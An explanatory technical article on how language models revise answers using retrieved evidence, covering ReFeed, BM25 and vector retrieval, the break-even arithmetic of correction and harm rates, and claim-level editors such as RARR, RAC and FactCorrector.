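# Revising language-model answers with retrieved evidence, and when the evidence misleads

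## What evidence feedback is and what a revision can do to an answer

Evidence feedback is outside information that a program gives a language model after the model has answered a question, so that it can answer again. Usually, the model writes a first answer (the draft), a search system looks for relevant documents, and the model writes a second answer (the revision) using those documents, all without human involvement. Developers build such systems because a model's training text stops at some date, contains mistakes, and mentions many facts too rarely for the model to learn them. A retrieved document can supply missing information or correct a mistake, but it can also lead the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

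Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Language Models via Plug-and-Play Retrieval Feedback*, asked text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, when season 3 of the television series "Grace and Frankie" came out. The model correctly answered March 24, 2017. Their system then searched Wikipedia using both the question and that answer, and retrieved a passage on the show's release history. One sentence in the passage lists the second, third and fourth seasons, followed by their dates: May 6, 2016; March 24, 2017; and January 19, 2018. Given this passage, the model changed its answer to January 19, 2018, the date of season 4.

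The passage is accurate and contains the right date, but the reader has to match three seasons with three dates in one sentence, and the model matched them incorrectly. The user would have received the right answer if the system had stopped at the draft.

### How a search system finds documents

The search system, called a retriever, scores the documents in a collection against a query and returns the few that score highest (ten in Yu and colleagues' system). Most retrievers score documents in one of two ways.

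The older way to retrieve documents is word matching, and its standard formula is BM25, developed in London in the 1980s and 1990s. BM25 adds up a score for every word that the query and the document share, regardless of word order. A rare word such as "Frankie" counts for more than a common one such as "season", and each repeat of a word adds less than the one before. The formula also lowers the scores of long documents, because they contain more words of every sort.

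The newer way is vector similarity. A neural network turns the query and each document into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. It is trained to give questions and the passages that answer them similar vectors. The retriever returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) illustrates the gain with a question about who the "bad guy" in "The Lord of the Rings" is. A useful passage calls Sauron a "villain". Word matching has trouble finding this passage because the key words differ, but the two phrases have similar vectors. Word matching can still compete, though. *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (Velev and Spitz, 2026) compared 33 retrievers on seven datasets. The vector-based NV-Embed-v2 came first on four of them, but SPLADE-v3, which matches words using weights from a neural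 network, rivalled it with a much shorter delay per query.

Both methods measure how well a document fits the query, not whether it is true, current, or about the exact thing asked. Huang and Deng (2026) write in *CounterRefine* that a first search aims at relevance to the topic rather than at telling one candidate answer from another. For example, a passage with the dates of every season of "Grace and Frankie" is an excellent match, by either method, for a question about season 3.

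### Searching first or answering first

A model can also answer without any documents, and this is called a closed-book answer. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) named the task "closed-book question answering" and used it to measure how much knowledge a model had stored during training.

The usual way to add documents is retrieve-then-read. The retriever searches with the question, and the model reads the results before writing its only answer, so there is no earlier draft for a revision to replace. Yu and colleagues also tried retrieve-then-read on the "Grace and Frankie" question. It gave the right date, although the passage it used also mentions January 19, 2018 as the start of season 4.

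Drafting an answer first lets the query include the draft, which supplies words the question lacks. Those words help the retriever find documents about that particular answer, whether they support or refute it. They can also bring up misleading passages. The one that misled the model on season 3 turned up only when the query included the answer.

Drafting first also affects how the model reads the documents, because its earlier answer is in view beside them and influences it toward the same answer. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) isolated this effect by giving models identical passages that contained the right answer, both with and without the model's own wrong closed-book answer earlier in the conversation. For Nemotron-3-Nano, one of the four models tested, a confidently worded wrong answer lowered accuracy by 16.1 percentage points. The experiment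 covered only questions that the models had first got wrong, so it doesn't show how far the same effect protects correct drafts.

A draft can itself be based on retrieved evidence. Huang and Deng's system, CounterRefine, retrieves evidence, drafts an answer from it, and then searches again with the draft included in the query.

### What the model receives as feedback

The simplest feedback is the retrieved documents themselves. Yu and colleagues give them to the model unchanged and let it work out what they imply for the draft.

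Other systems add a critic before the revision. The critic is a model or program that compares the draft with the documents and describes what is wrong and sometimes how to fix it. Peng and colleagues had ChatGPT write this kind of feedback in 2023. Unlike a page of raw text, a critique can point directly to the wrong date or name. But it requires another model call and can introduce another misreading, since the critic can confuse season 3 with season 4 as easily as the model that wrote the draft.

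A critic can also work without outside evidence. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) prints instructions for such a critic, telling it to be a "strict, skeptical, and meticulous critic", judge the answer "purely on the evidence provided", and report an error only where it can identify a specific mistake. But the instructions provide only the question and the proposed answer. On a question of fact, the critic can therefore rely only on what it learned in training, which is also the source of the error if the same model wrote the draft. Researchers call revision without new information intrinsic self-correction. It falls outside evidence feedback but is a useful comparison because it isolates the effect of a second look.

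People could write this feedback instead, and human judgements have greatly improved language models such as InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on the preferences of paid labellers. Yu and colleagues argue for automating it because human feedback takes money and time, and is not available while a user waits for an answer to a new question. But with automated feedback, nobody compares the draft with the revision, so nobody notices when a revision removes a correct date.

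### The four outcomes

Anyone who knows the true answer to a question can grade the draft and the revision separately, and there are then four possible results:

- A right draft stays right.
- A right draft turns wrong, as with "Grace and Frankie".
- A wrong draft turns right.
- A wrong draft stays wrong, because the model repeats its error, replaces it with a new one, or gives no answer.

*Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) shows both kinds of change in one system, built on the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. When asked who wrote the song "Going to Kansas City", the model first answered Charlie Christian, then corrected itself after receiving a passage that named Jerry Leiber and Mike Stoller. When asked for the second wife of Henry VIII, it first gave the right answer, Anne Boleyn, then switched to Anne of Cleves after receiving a film summary that calls Anne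 Boleyn his second wife and mentions Anne of Cleves later. This mistake closely resembles the season 3 error from three years earlier, which involved a different model.

Three quantities settle whether the revisions pay on balance. Let *a* be the share of drafts that are right. Let *c*, the correction rate, be the share of wrong drafts that revision turns right, and let *h*, the harm rate, be the share of right drafts that it turns wrong. The right answers after revision are the right drafts that survived plus the wrong ones that revision mended:

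accuracy after revision = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Subtracting *a* leaves a change of (1 − *a*)*c* − *ah*. Revision raises accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *ah*.

Suppose, as an invented example, that revision corrects 20% of wrong drafts and breaks 5% of right ones, so *c* = 0.20 and *h* = 0.05. If 70% of the drafts are right, revision corrects 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% of all answers and breaks 0.70 × 0.05 = 3.5%, so accuracy rises by 2.5 points. If 95% of the drafts are right, the same procedure corrects 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% and breaks 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75%, so accuracy falls by 3.75 points. It falls because there are far fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to break. At these rates, revision improves accuracy only when fewer than 80% of the drafts are right.

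So the more accurate the drafts, the lower the harm rate must be for revision to help. The condition can also be written as *c*/*h* > *a*/(1 − *a*), which means the correction rate must be more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times the harm rate. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calculates that this multiple is 3 when 75% of drafts are right and 19 when 95% are. At 95%, a harm rate above 1 in 19 (about 5.3%) lowers overall accuracy even if revision corrects every wrong draft.

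The same arithmetic applies to measured results. The table lists two systems that revise using retrieved evidence and two cases of revision without evidence, which come from Zhang (2026), *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* The four outcomes are percentages of all answers. The last two columns are percentages of the right drafts and the wrong drafts, respectively, calculated from the published figures where the source does not give them.

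| Setting | Right stays right | Right turns wrong | Wrong turns right | Wrong stays wrong | *h* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wikipedia passages found by vector similarity (Kashani Motlagh and colleagues) | 44.3 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 43.3 | 6.4 | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, web search (Huang and Deng) | 63.5 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 32.1 | 0.3 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school arithmetic, no evidence (Zhang) | 14.1 | 3.3 | 28.9 | 53.7 | 19.1 | 35.0 |
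| Llama 3.1 70B, yes/no reading questions, no new evidence (Zhang) | 84.5 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 6.9 | 5.4 | 35.0 |

Zhang's two cases have the same correction rate. The 8B model made almost a fifth of its right answers wrong but still gained 25.5 points, because only 17% of its drafts were right. The 70B model made a far smaller share of its right answers wrong but lost 1.1 points, because 89% of its drafts were right. These cases show the effect from the invented example in real counts, but they don't establish which model revises better, because the tasks differ too.

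Kashani Motlagh and colleagues' system gained 6.3 points with drafts that were right less than half the time. If *c* and *h* stayed the same, revision would stop helping once about 73% of the drafts were right. Both rates would probably change with a stronger model, though. Its remaining mistakes are harder to correct, which should lower *c*, and evidence may mislead it less often, which would lower *h*. There is some evidence that harm differs between models. In the same study, revision turned 1.2 to 1.6% of all drafts from right to wrong with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, compared with 3.1 to 3.3% with Llama. Huang and Deng's system keeps the draft unless a proposed change passes a series of checks. Out of 4,326 answers, it corrected 180 and made 8 right ones wrong. At its measured values of *c* and *h*, revision would keep helping until about 97% of the drafts were right.

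A model that changes its wrong answers more readily than its right ones can still lose accuracy. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) gave five models yes/no questions with the evidence needed to answer them, then told each model, without giving reasons, that a specialist assistant disagreed. All five reversed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, and for some the share was four to six times as large. Yet all five lost accuracy, by between 1.9 and 16.1 points. Because most of their first answers were right, they would have had to reverse wrong answers at roughly five to nine times the rate of right ones to break even.

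Accuracy before and after revision is not enough to work out how often a model corrects wrong answers and how often it changes right answers to wrong ones. Reitich illustrates this with a 2024 result from Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 reconsidered its answers to 200 school arithmetic problems without outside help and went from 191 right to 183. The model may have corrected none of its 9 wrong answers and made 8 right ones wrong, or corrected all 9 and made 17 right ones wrong.

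## Drafting a short answer, retrieving evidence on it and revising it

ReFeed, the system that lost the right date for "Grace and Frankie", is a simple example of drafting, searching and revising. It needs no training. The language model and the search engine stay as they are, and a program passes text between them:

1. The model receives the question and writes a draft by greedy decoding, which means that it always picks the most probable next piece of text. This makes the results easier to reproduce.
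2. The program joins the question and the draft into one query, and a retriever such as BM25 returns the ten best-matching passages from Wikipedia.
3. The model receives the question, the draft and the ten passages in one prompt and answers again. It may repeat the draft, reword it or replace it.

The full system also compares the two answers and returns the one to which the model gave the higher average probability.

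Yu and colleagues use two formulas to set this apart from retrieve-then-read. Let *q* be the question, *y* the final answer, and *d*ᵢ one of the retrieved passages. In retrieve-then-read, the probability of an answer is

P(*y* | *q*) = Σᵢ P(*y* | *q*, *d*ᵢ) · P(*d*ᵢ | *q*)

Here P(*d*ᵢ | *q*) is the weight that a passage gets for this question, and P(*y* | *q*, *d*ᵢ) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* after reading the passage. ReFeed adds a draft, *y*₀:

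P(*y* | *q*) = Σᵢ P(*y* | *q*, *d*ᵢ, *y*₀) · P(*d*ᵢ | *q*, *y*₀) · P(*y*₀ | *q*)

The program puts the top ten passages into one prompt and takes what the model writes, without computing either sum. But the formulas separate the draft's effect on the search from its effect on how the model reads the passages. A developer could have one effect without the other, for instance by searching with the draft and then leaving it out of the prompt. ReFeed has both, so we can't tell from its lead over retrieve-then-read which one is responsible.

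### The scores, and what plain retrieval did to TriviaQA

Yu and colleagues tested ReFeed on three sets of questions with short answers. Natural Questions contains questions people typed into Google, TriviaQA contains quiz questions, and HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The scores below are exact match, the percentage of answers that match an accepted answer, ignoring small differences in form. Zero-shot prompts contained no solved examples, and few-shot prompts contained a few. Codex is an OpenAI model trained on text and program code. OpenAI replaced both models long ago, so the absolute scores are mainly of historical interest.

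| Model and prompt | Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, zero-shot | Closed-book | 29.9 | 65.8 | 26.0 |
| | Retrieve-then-read | 31.7 | 61.4 | 35.2 |
| | ReFeed | 39.6 | 68.9 | 41.5 |
| text-davinci-003, few-shot | Closed-book | 36.5 | 71.2 | 31.2 |
| | Retrieve-then-read | 34.3 | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| | ReFeed | 40.1 | 71.8 | 41.5 |
| Codex, few-shot | Closed-book | 41.6 | 73.3 | 32.5 |
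| | Retrieve-then-read | 43.9 | 75.5 | 41.5 |
| | ReFeed | 46.4 | 76.6 | 43.5 |

In the zero-shot test, plain retrieval lowered text-davinci-003's TriviaQA score by 4.4 points. One likely reason is that the model already answered about two thirds of the questions correctly without retrieval, so the passages had more chances to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one. That can't be the whole explanation, because Codex answered even more questions correctly without retrieval and still gained 2.2 points from it. Codex may have been better at ignoring unhelpful passages.

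ReFeed came first in all nine comparisons, but its zero-shot lead is less impressive than it looks. Retrieve-then-read was a weak competitor in the zero-shot setting. GenRead, in which the model writes its own background passages and retrieves nothing, beat it on all three datasets (scoring 32.5, 66.2 and 36.4). With solved examples, ReFeed's gain over the closed-book score also shrank, from 9.7 points to 3.6 on Natural Questions and from 3.1 to 0.6 on TriviaQA. The examples don't contain the answers to the test questions, but they show the model what form an answer should take, which matters under exact match. Some of the zero-shot gain may therefore have come from better-formatted answers rather than better facts.

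### Sampling several drafts

A search based on one draft relies on a single guess at the answer. In a fuller version of ReFeed, the model writes several drafts by nucleus sampling, which picks each next piece of text at random from the likelier candidates, so the drafts can differ. The program searches once for each draft, using the question and the draft together as the query. It then pools the passages, removes duplicates, ranks the rest by their similarity to the query and keeps ten. The final prompt contains all the drafts and those ten passages.

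This helps most when the drafts disagree, because the search then covers different possible answers without anyone having to name them in advance. If the model is confidently wrong, every sample may repeat the same error, and the extra searches will add little. Because only ten passages are kept, the ranking method also matters. If the program ranks by raw BM25 scores, passages found with a long draft have an advantage over those found with a short one, because a long draft gives them more words to match.

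Yu and colleagues measured the benefit of extra drafts by going back to a single draft, using Codex with solved examples. The score fell from 46.4 to 45.1 on Natural Questions, from 76.6 to 75.9 on TriviaQA and from 43.5 to 42.1 on HotpotQA, an average loss of 1.1 points. ReFeed's average lead over retrieve-then-read with Codex fell from 1.9 points to 0.7, so more than half of it depended on the extra drafts. On TriviaQA the single-draft lead was 0.4 points, which is small enough that it could be chance. Each extra draft requires another pass through the model and another search.

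### What the draft does to the search

Even a wrong draft can add useful words to a search. Asked when the film "Deadpool 2" was being released, text-davinci-003 answered June 1, 2018. A search with the question alone returned a passage about casting that gave June 1 as the release date. The studio, Fox, had planned that date earlier but later changed it, so retrieve-then-read also answered June 1. A search with the question and the draft returned a different passage, which said the film came out on May 18, "having been previously scheduled for release on June 1 of that year". ReFeed then changed its answer to May 18.

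The wrong date led to the correction because the passage contains both dates, and the words of the wrong one raised the passage's score. This works for errors that somebody has written about, such as postponed dates, former office-holders and popular misattributions. If the model had made up a date that nobody ever announced, nobody would have written a passage correcting it.

The draft had a different effect when the question was who sings the theme song of season 5 of "The Wire". The model first answered Tom Waits. Searching with the question alone found a passage naming Steve Earle as the performer, yet retrieve-then-read still answered Tom Waits. With the draft in the query, the search also returned the page on the song, "Way Down in the Hole", which identifies Waits as its writer. The model then correctly revised its answer to Steve Earle. Yu and colleagues think the page made Waits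 a less likely answer to a question about the singer because it gave him another role. This is a plausible reading of a single case, but seeing the draft may also have influenced the model's revision.

The same mechanism can also make retrieval worse. Suppose a model credits a little-known novel to the wrong author. The author's rare name weighs heavily in the query, so pages about that author's other books can displace the page on the novel from the results. If a few websites make the same mistake, their pages match both the question and the draft, so they rank at the top. The model then reads several passages that agree with its error and none that contradicts it. Correct drafts are also at risk, as the "Grace and Frankie" case showed.

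### Evidence on whether the draft helps

Much of the recent evidence comes from query expansion, a closely related technique in which a model writes a short passage on the question and a program adds it to the query. In *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested two such methods with seven language models on three fact-checking datasets. One of them, Query2doc, repeats the original query five times before the generated passage to keep the passage from outweighing it. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, passages from GPT-4o-mini raised the share of the reference evidence found in the top five results (recall) from 31.0% to 36.4%.

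Yoon and colleagues then split the claims by whether the generated passage contained a sentence that follows from the reference evidence, that is, whether the model already knew something relevant to the claim. Recall was 40.5% when it did, which was about three quarters of the time, and 23.8% when it didn't, well below the 31.0% for searching with the plain claim. This comparison probably exaggerates the harm, because the 31.0% covers all the claims, and those the model knows nothing about are likely to be obscure and hard to search for with any query. Still, the pattern held for all seven models with few exceptions. Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*.

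This is a problem for a revision system because a model's own words help the search most when the model already has the facts, and in those cases the draft is probably right and needs no revision.

Pagadala and colleagues found something similar with search agents, which are models that write their own queries over many rounds. They gave two agents 100 difficult questions with no suggested answer, a wrong one (usually the model's own earlier guess) or the correct one. For Qwen3.5, recall of the pages containing the answer was 50.4% with no suggestion, 51.4% with a wrong one and 57.9% with the correct one. For Nemotron it was 24.6%, 31.4% and 35.2%. So seeing the correct answer helped the search, and seeing a wrong one did not hurt it on average. But suggesting a wrong answer raised the share of final answers that gave it from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. Nemotron's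 searches had not found a page with the right answer in any of the 21 cases where it gave the suggested wrong one, whereas Qwen3.5's had found such a page in eight of its ten cases.

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) found that a user's wrong suggestion harmed some models' searches far more than others'. They built fictional worlds of 19 to 29 short documents, with equal support for a right and a wrong answer, and had a user mention the wrong one as a belief to check. With the suggestion, GPT-5.6 Luna found a document supporting the right answer 55.5 percentage points less often, and its accuracy fell by 43.5 points. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the drops were 41 and 42 points. For six of the nine models compared, the rate of finding such a document changed by no more than 2 points.

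Luna tended to repeat the suggested name in its queries, and the search tool matched words, so Xiao and Yu can't tell whether the model was looking for agreement or merely copying the name. This distinction hardly matters for a system like ReFeed, which copies the draft into every query by design. It matters more that the suggestion came from a user rather than from the model's own draft. When the models stated a first guess of their own before searching, which is closer to writing a draft, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

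These two experiments may disagree partly because they used different types of retriever. Pagadala and colleagues used vector similarity, which depends less on a repeated name than word matching does. But the models, the questions and the wording of the suggestions also differed, and neither team varied the retriever in a way that would show whether this explanation is right.

### Searching for contrary evidence

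If a draft can pull the search towards agreement, an obvious remedy is to ask for evidence against it. Xiao and Yu tried this by telling the models, in one added instruction, to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis before answering. After a wrong suggestion, the instruction raised accuracy for Luna and Sol. It also raised Qwen3-Next's accuracy by 23 points, and that model opened more documents that supported the right answer. GLM-5 improved by 30.1 points while opening hardly any more of these documents. MiniMax M2.5 opened 7 points more of them but became 10.5 points less accurate. The instruction is easy to add, but a developer can't assume that it will help a given model, or that any gain comes from a better search.

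In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) slanted the search text itself. For each of 500 claims, Llama 3.1 8B wrote passages that supported the claim, refuted it or gave both sides, and a fact-checking system searched with each kind separately. The supporting and refuting searches had only 42% of their combined documents in common, but the overall mix of verdicts barely changed. Searching with supporting passages shifted 4% of the verdicts from "refuted" to "supported", and the other two kinds changed no category by more than one percentage point.

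Bakke and Heggelund's conclusion that the verdicts are robust to the choice of evidence seems too generous, because totals can stay the same while individual verdicts change in both directions. The system's overall score, which also depends on the quality of the evidence, was 0.518 with the ordinary search, 0.522 with balanced passages, 0.49 with refuting passages and 0.48 with supporting ones. On these figures, asking only for contrary evidence was slightly worse than asking for both sides. The model also refused to write at least one supporting passage for 94 of the 500 claims, including the claim that 5G causes COVID-19, but refused a refuting passage for only 2. A system that asks for both sides can therefore end up with a one-sided search on sensitive subjects.

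A system can also leave the draft out of the query and search for whatever is still missing. *FAIR-RAG*, by Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli (2025), lists the facts that a question requires, marks those that the retrieved passages already establish, and writes new queries for the rest. On HotpotQA it scored 0.453 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, against 0.370 for Iter-RetGen, which puts its whole previous output into the next query. The two systems differ in much more than their queries, and FAIR-RAG already scored 0.398 after one round, before it had written any queries for missing facts. With three rounds it scored 0.447, which is better evidence that those queries help, although any extra searching might have helped somewhat.

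A system can also run several kinds of query and pool the results. CounterRefine searches with the question, with the question plus the draft and, when the question asks for a person, place, date or number, with the draft alone. Searching for a name alone can bring up a page about that person, which might reveal a mismatch with the question, but a year such as 1942 matches a huge number of irrelevant pages. Huang and Deng tested what the draft contributes by running the second search with only the original question, on 300 HotpotQA questions. The scores were the same as the full system's, 76.0 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 71.7 with GPT-5. But the test could hardly have shown a difference, because in this version of HotpotQA each question comes with its own small set of paragraphs, normally ten, and the first search could already keep up to ten, which left little or nothing for the second to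 find.

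## Checking and editing a long answer claim by claim

Unlike a single date or name, an answer of several paragraphs usually mixes true and false statements. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) used 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, which human annotators had checked claim by claim. The average biography made 31 claims, and the annotators found support for 20 of them. ReFeed, which asks the model for a whole new answer, might fix some of the 11 unsupported claims in such a biography, but it could also change the 20 supported ones.

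The four outcomes of revision therefore apply to each claim rather than to the answer as a whole. A long revision can also omit claims from the draft or add new ones.

### RARR: small edits, one passage at a time

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, built the editor that later systems imitate or compete with. It takes a finished text from any language model and works through four steps:

1. A language model, PaLM, reads the draft and writes questions covering everything in it that needs checking. The program runs this step three times and pools the questions.
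2. Google Search finds web pages for each question. The program cuts them into passages of four sentences, and a ranking model keeps the best matches.
3. For each passage in turn, PaLM works out what the draft and the passage each imply as the answer to the question, and decides whether they agree.
4. If they disagree, PaLM identifies the words at fault and changes as little as possible. The program discards any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the text.

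One of the examples that teach PaLM the task is a draft about the nasal cycle, which claims that the nostrils switch about every 45 minutes during sleep. A search for "How often do your nostrils switch?" finds an article that gives an average of about 2 hours, and the edit changes only the number. The edited sentence still goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the quoted passage doesn't mention sleep.

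Gao and colleagues score a revision on two measures. Attribution is the percentage of its sentences that annotators consider fully backed by the retrieved evidence. Preservation measures how much of the draft survives. It is zero if the revision changes the draft's intent, and otherwise it falls as more characters are changed. Neither measure is enough alone. For example, an editor could reach full attribution by replacing the draft with a retrieved web page.

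Attribution is also different from truth. One draft said that California produces the most peaches. Searching with that sentence returned an article that made the same claim, but searching with the question "Which state produces the most peaches?" returned a newer article that named South Carolina. A revision that followed either article would get a full attribution score.

The table compares RARR with EFEC, an earlier editor trained on single sentences from Wikipedia. Both used the same retrieved evidence. The models that wrote the drafts are long out of date, so the difference between the editors matters more than the scores.

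| Drafts | Editor | Attribution before | Attribution after | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, factual answers | RARR | 35.4 | 43.4 | 83.1 |
| | EFEC | 35.4 | 48.3 | 10.4 |
| PaLM, chains of reasoning | RARR | 24.5 | 31.5 | 84.6 |
| | EFEC | 24.5 | 51.7 | 3.8 |
| LaMDA, replies in a dialogue | RARR | 13.2 | 28.3 | 78.1 |
| | EFEC | 13.2 | 48.7 | 23.7 |

EFEC scores higher on attribution in all three cases, largely because it drops whatever is hard to support. One draft named the judge who headed an Indian pay commission, said that the commission began in 2014, and gave 2016 as the year of its report. EFEC reduced this to one sentence about 2014. RARR corrected 2016 to 2015 and kept everything else.

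The agreement check in step 3 protects claims that need no edit. When Gao and colleagues removed it, so that every passage triggered an edit, attribution and preservation both fell on the factual answers. In one case, a draft said that ocean currents had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. A general article on invasive species mentioned ships' ballast water, so the editor replaced "ocean currents" with ballast water.

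The limit on edit size does less to protect true claims, because a small edit can make a true claim false. One draft contained the correct claim that the series "In the Heat of the Night" aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992. RARR found a page advertising the series on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and replaced NBC with MeTV, a change of four characters.

Editing one claim can also leave the text inconsistent. A draft said that Homer Simpson has five fingers and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected the number to four but kept the conclusion that one hand was enough. Such inconsistencies may help explain why the revised chains of reasoning led to slightly fewer right answers than the originals, although misleading evidence probably contributed too.

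### Correcting only what the evidence contradicts

RARR was much less useful on drafts that were already good. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *RAC*, ran it on biographies by GPT-3.5-Turbo and measured the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. RARR raised this share from 78.9% to 79.6% for biographies written without retrieved documents, but lowered it from 93.4% to 85.5% for biographies written with them. CRITIC, which searches and critiques before revising, lowered the latter share less, to 92.0%. Li and Flanigan were comparing RARR with their own method, but the results are consistent with the break-even arithmetic for short answers.

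Li and Flanigan's own system, RAC, splits the draft into claims and compares them with documents retrieved once for the whole task. It labels each claim true, false or not mentioned, and corrects only the false ones. RAC then gives the model the full list, including the unchanged claims, and prompts it to revise the draft to match. For drafts written without retrieval, RAC skips the labels and sends every claim for correction, because many of them need it. Li and Flanigan found that correcting every claim in better drafts introduced new errors.

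The NBC error would still get through if the labels were based on one misleading page. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) addresses this by checking each claim against the original news article, Wikipedia and the open web. Two models from different developers judge the evidence, and a third edits only the claims whose contradiction score exceeds a threshold. Xie and Ni keep the edits small partly because a rewrite can change a story's emphasis even when every fact in it is right.

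### How FactCorrector weighs conflicting passages

RARR handles passages one at a time and has no explicit way to settle a conflict between them. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, address this by calculating a probability for each claim from all the passages that bear on it. Their critic is FactReasoner, which an overlapping team at IBM had built the year before. The full procedure has seven steps:

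1. A model splits the draft into claims and replaces pronouns and incomplete names, so that each claim makes sense by itself.
2. For each claim, a model writes a search query. The program keeps the top three Google results, with up to 4,000 characters from each page.
3. A model compares the passages with the claims. For each pair it reports entailment, contradiction or no relation, with a probability.
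4. The program joins claims and passages in a graph and calculates the probability that each claim is true.
5. It labels a claim true above 0.5, false below 0.5 and unverified at exactly 0.5, the value a claim keeps when no passage bears on it.
6. A model receives the draft, the false and unverified claims, and the passages linked to each false claim. It corrects the false claims and removes the unverified ones.
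7. The program checks the revision in the same way. If the share of supported claims has risen, the revision replaces the draft and the cycle repeats until that share reaches a set threshold. If it hasn't risen, the program keeps the previous version and stops.

In the graph, every claim and every passage can be true or false. Each starts with a prior, which is its probability before the program considers any links. A claim starts at 0.5. A passage from a reliable source starts at a high value such as 0.99, and one from a less reliable source starts lower. Each prior and each link contributes a number, called a factor, and the probability of any combination *x* of true and false values is the product of these factors:

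P(*x*) = (1/*Z*) ∏ⱼ *f*ⱼ(*x*)

*Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a passage entails a claim with probability *p*. If the passage is true, the link contributes *p* when the claim is true and 1 − *p* when it is false. A contradiction swaps these two numbers. If the passage is false, the link contributes *p* either way, so it isn't evidence for or against the claim.

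Marinescu and colleagues give an example with one claim and two passages, which we can work through by hand. Passage 1 entails the claim with probability 0.8, passage 2 contradicts it with probability 0.9, and both have a prior of 0.99. The claim's own prior of 0.5 cancels out, leaving these weights:

- Claim true: 0.8 × (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.0864
- Claim false: (0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8) × 0.9 = 0.1854

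The probability that the claim is true is 0.0864 / (0.0864 + 0.1854) = 0.32, so the program labels it false. Marinescu and colleagues then add a third passage, which contradicts passage 2 but does not address the claim. The probability rises to 0.59, so the label changes to true.

The priors matter just as much. If we lower the prior of passage 2 from 0.99 to 0.6 in the two-passage example, the claim's probability rises to 0.64. A developer's guess about how much to trust a website can therefore determine whether the system rewrites a claim.

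The graph's advantage depends on where the passages come from. Using Llama 3.1 70B and Wikipedia passages on the 157 biographies, FactReasoner scored 0.83 on F1, which here balances finding the supported claims against wrongly accepting others. An older method, which asks the model whether the passages support a claim, scored 0.73. With Google results, which FactCorrector uses, FactReasoner again scored 0.83, but the older method scored 0.82. FactReasoner also accepted too many claims with Google results, 24 per biography compared with the annotators' 20. Links between passages, which determine the result in the three-passage example, made almost no difference on the biographies because most of the linked passages contained the same information.

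Comparing every passage with every claim takes one model call per pair. An answer with 8 claims and 24 retrieved passages needs 192 calls. If the revision has 15 claims and 45 passages, checking it takes another 675.

### What factual precision leaves out

The share of supported claims that controls the loop is called factual precision:

factual precision = supported claims / all claims in the answer

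Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also report recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by a fixed number *K*, capped at 1. They set *K* to the median number of claims per answer. The table applies both measures to an invented draft with six supported and two unsupported claims, using a *K* of 8.

| Version | Supported claims | All claims | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 6 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
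| Corrects both errors | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Deletes both errors | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Deletes both errors and three supported claims | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Adds four supported claims, corrects nothing | 10 | 12 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

FactCorrector's loop would accept all four revisions because each has a higher precision, or share of supported claims, than the draft. The loop can reject a revision that lowers precision, but not one that removes half of the draft's correct claims without lowering precision.

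### FactCorrector's results

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested three kinds of draft. The first came from VELI5, their own collection of answers to questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Half of these are popular answers written by people, and half are false answers that they asked a model to write. The other two kinds were biographies written by ChatGPT and answers by Llama 3.3 70B to questions from a history forum.

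They also tried two simpler methods, in which a model rewrites the draft using either its own knowledge or documents found by searching with only the question. The table gives mean factual precision.

| Drafts | Model | Draft | FactCorrector | Own knowledge | Documents for the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VELI5 | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| | Mixtral 8x22B | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
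| | Granite 4.0 small | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Biographies | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| | Mixtral 8x22B | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| | Granite 4.0 small | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| History answers | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| | Mixtral 8x22B | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
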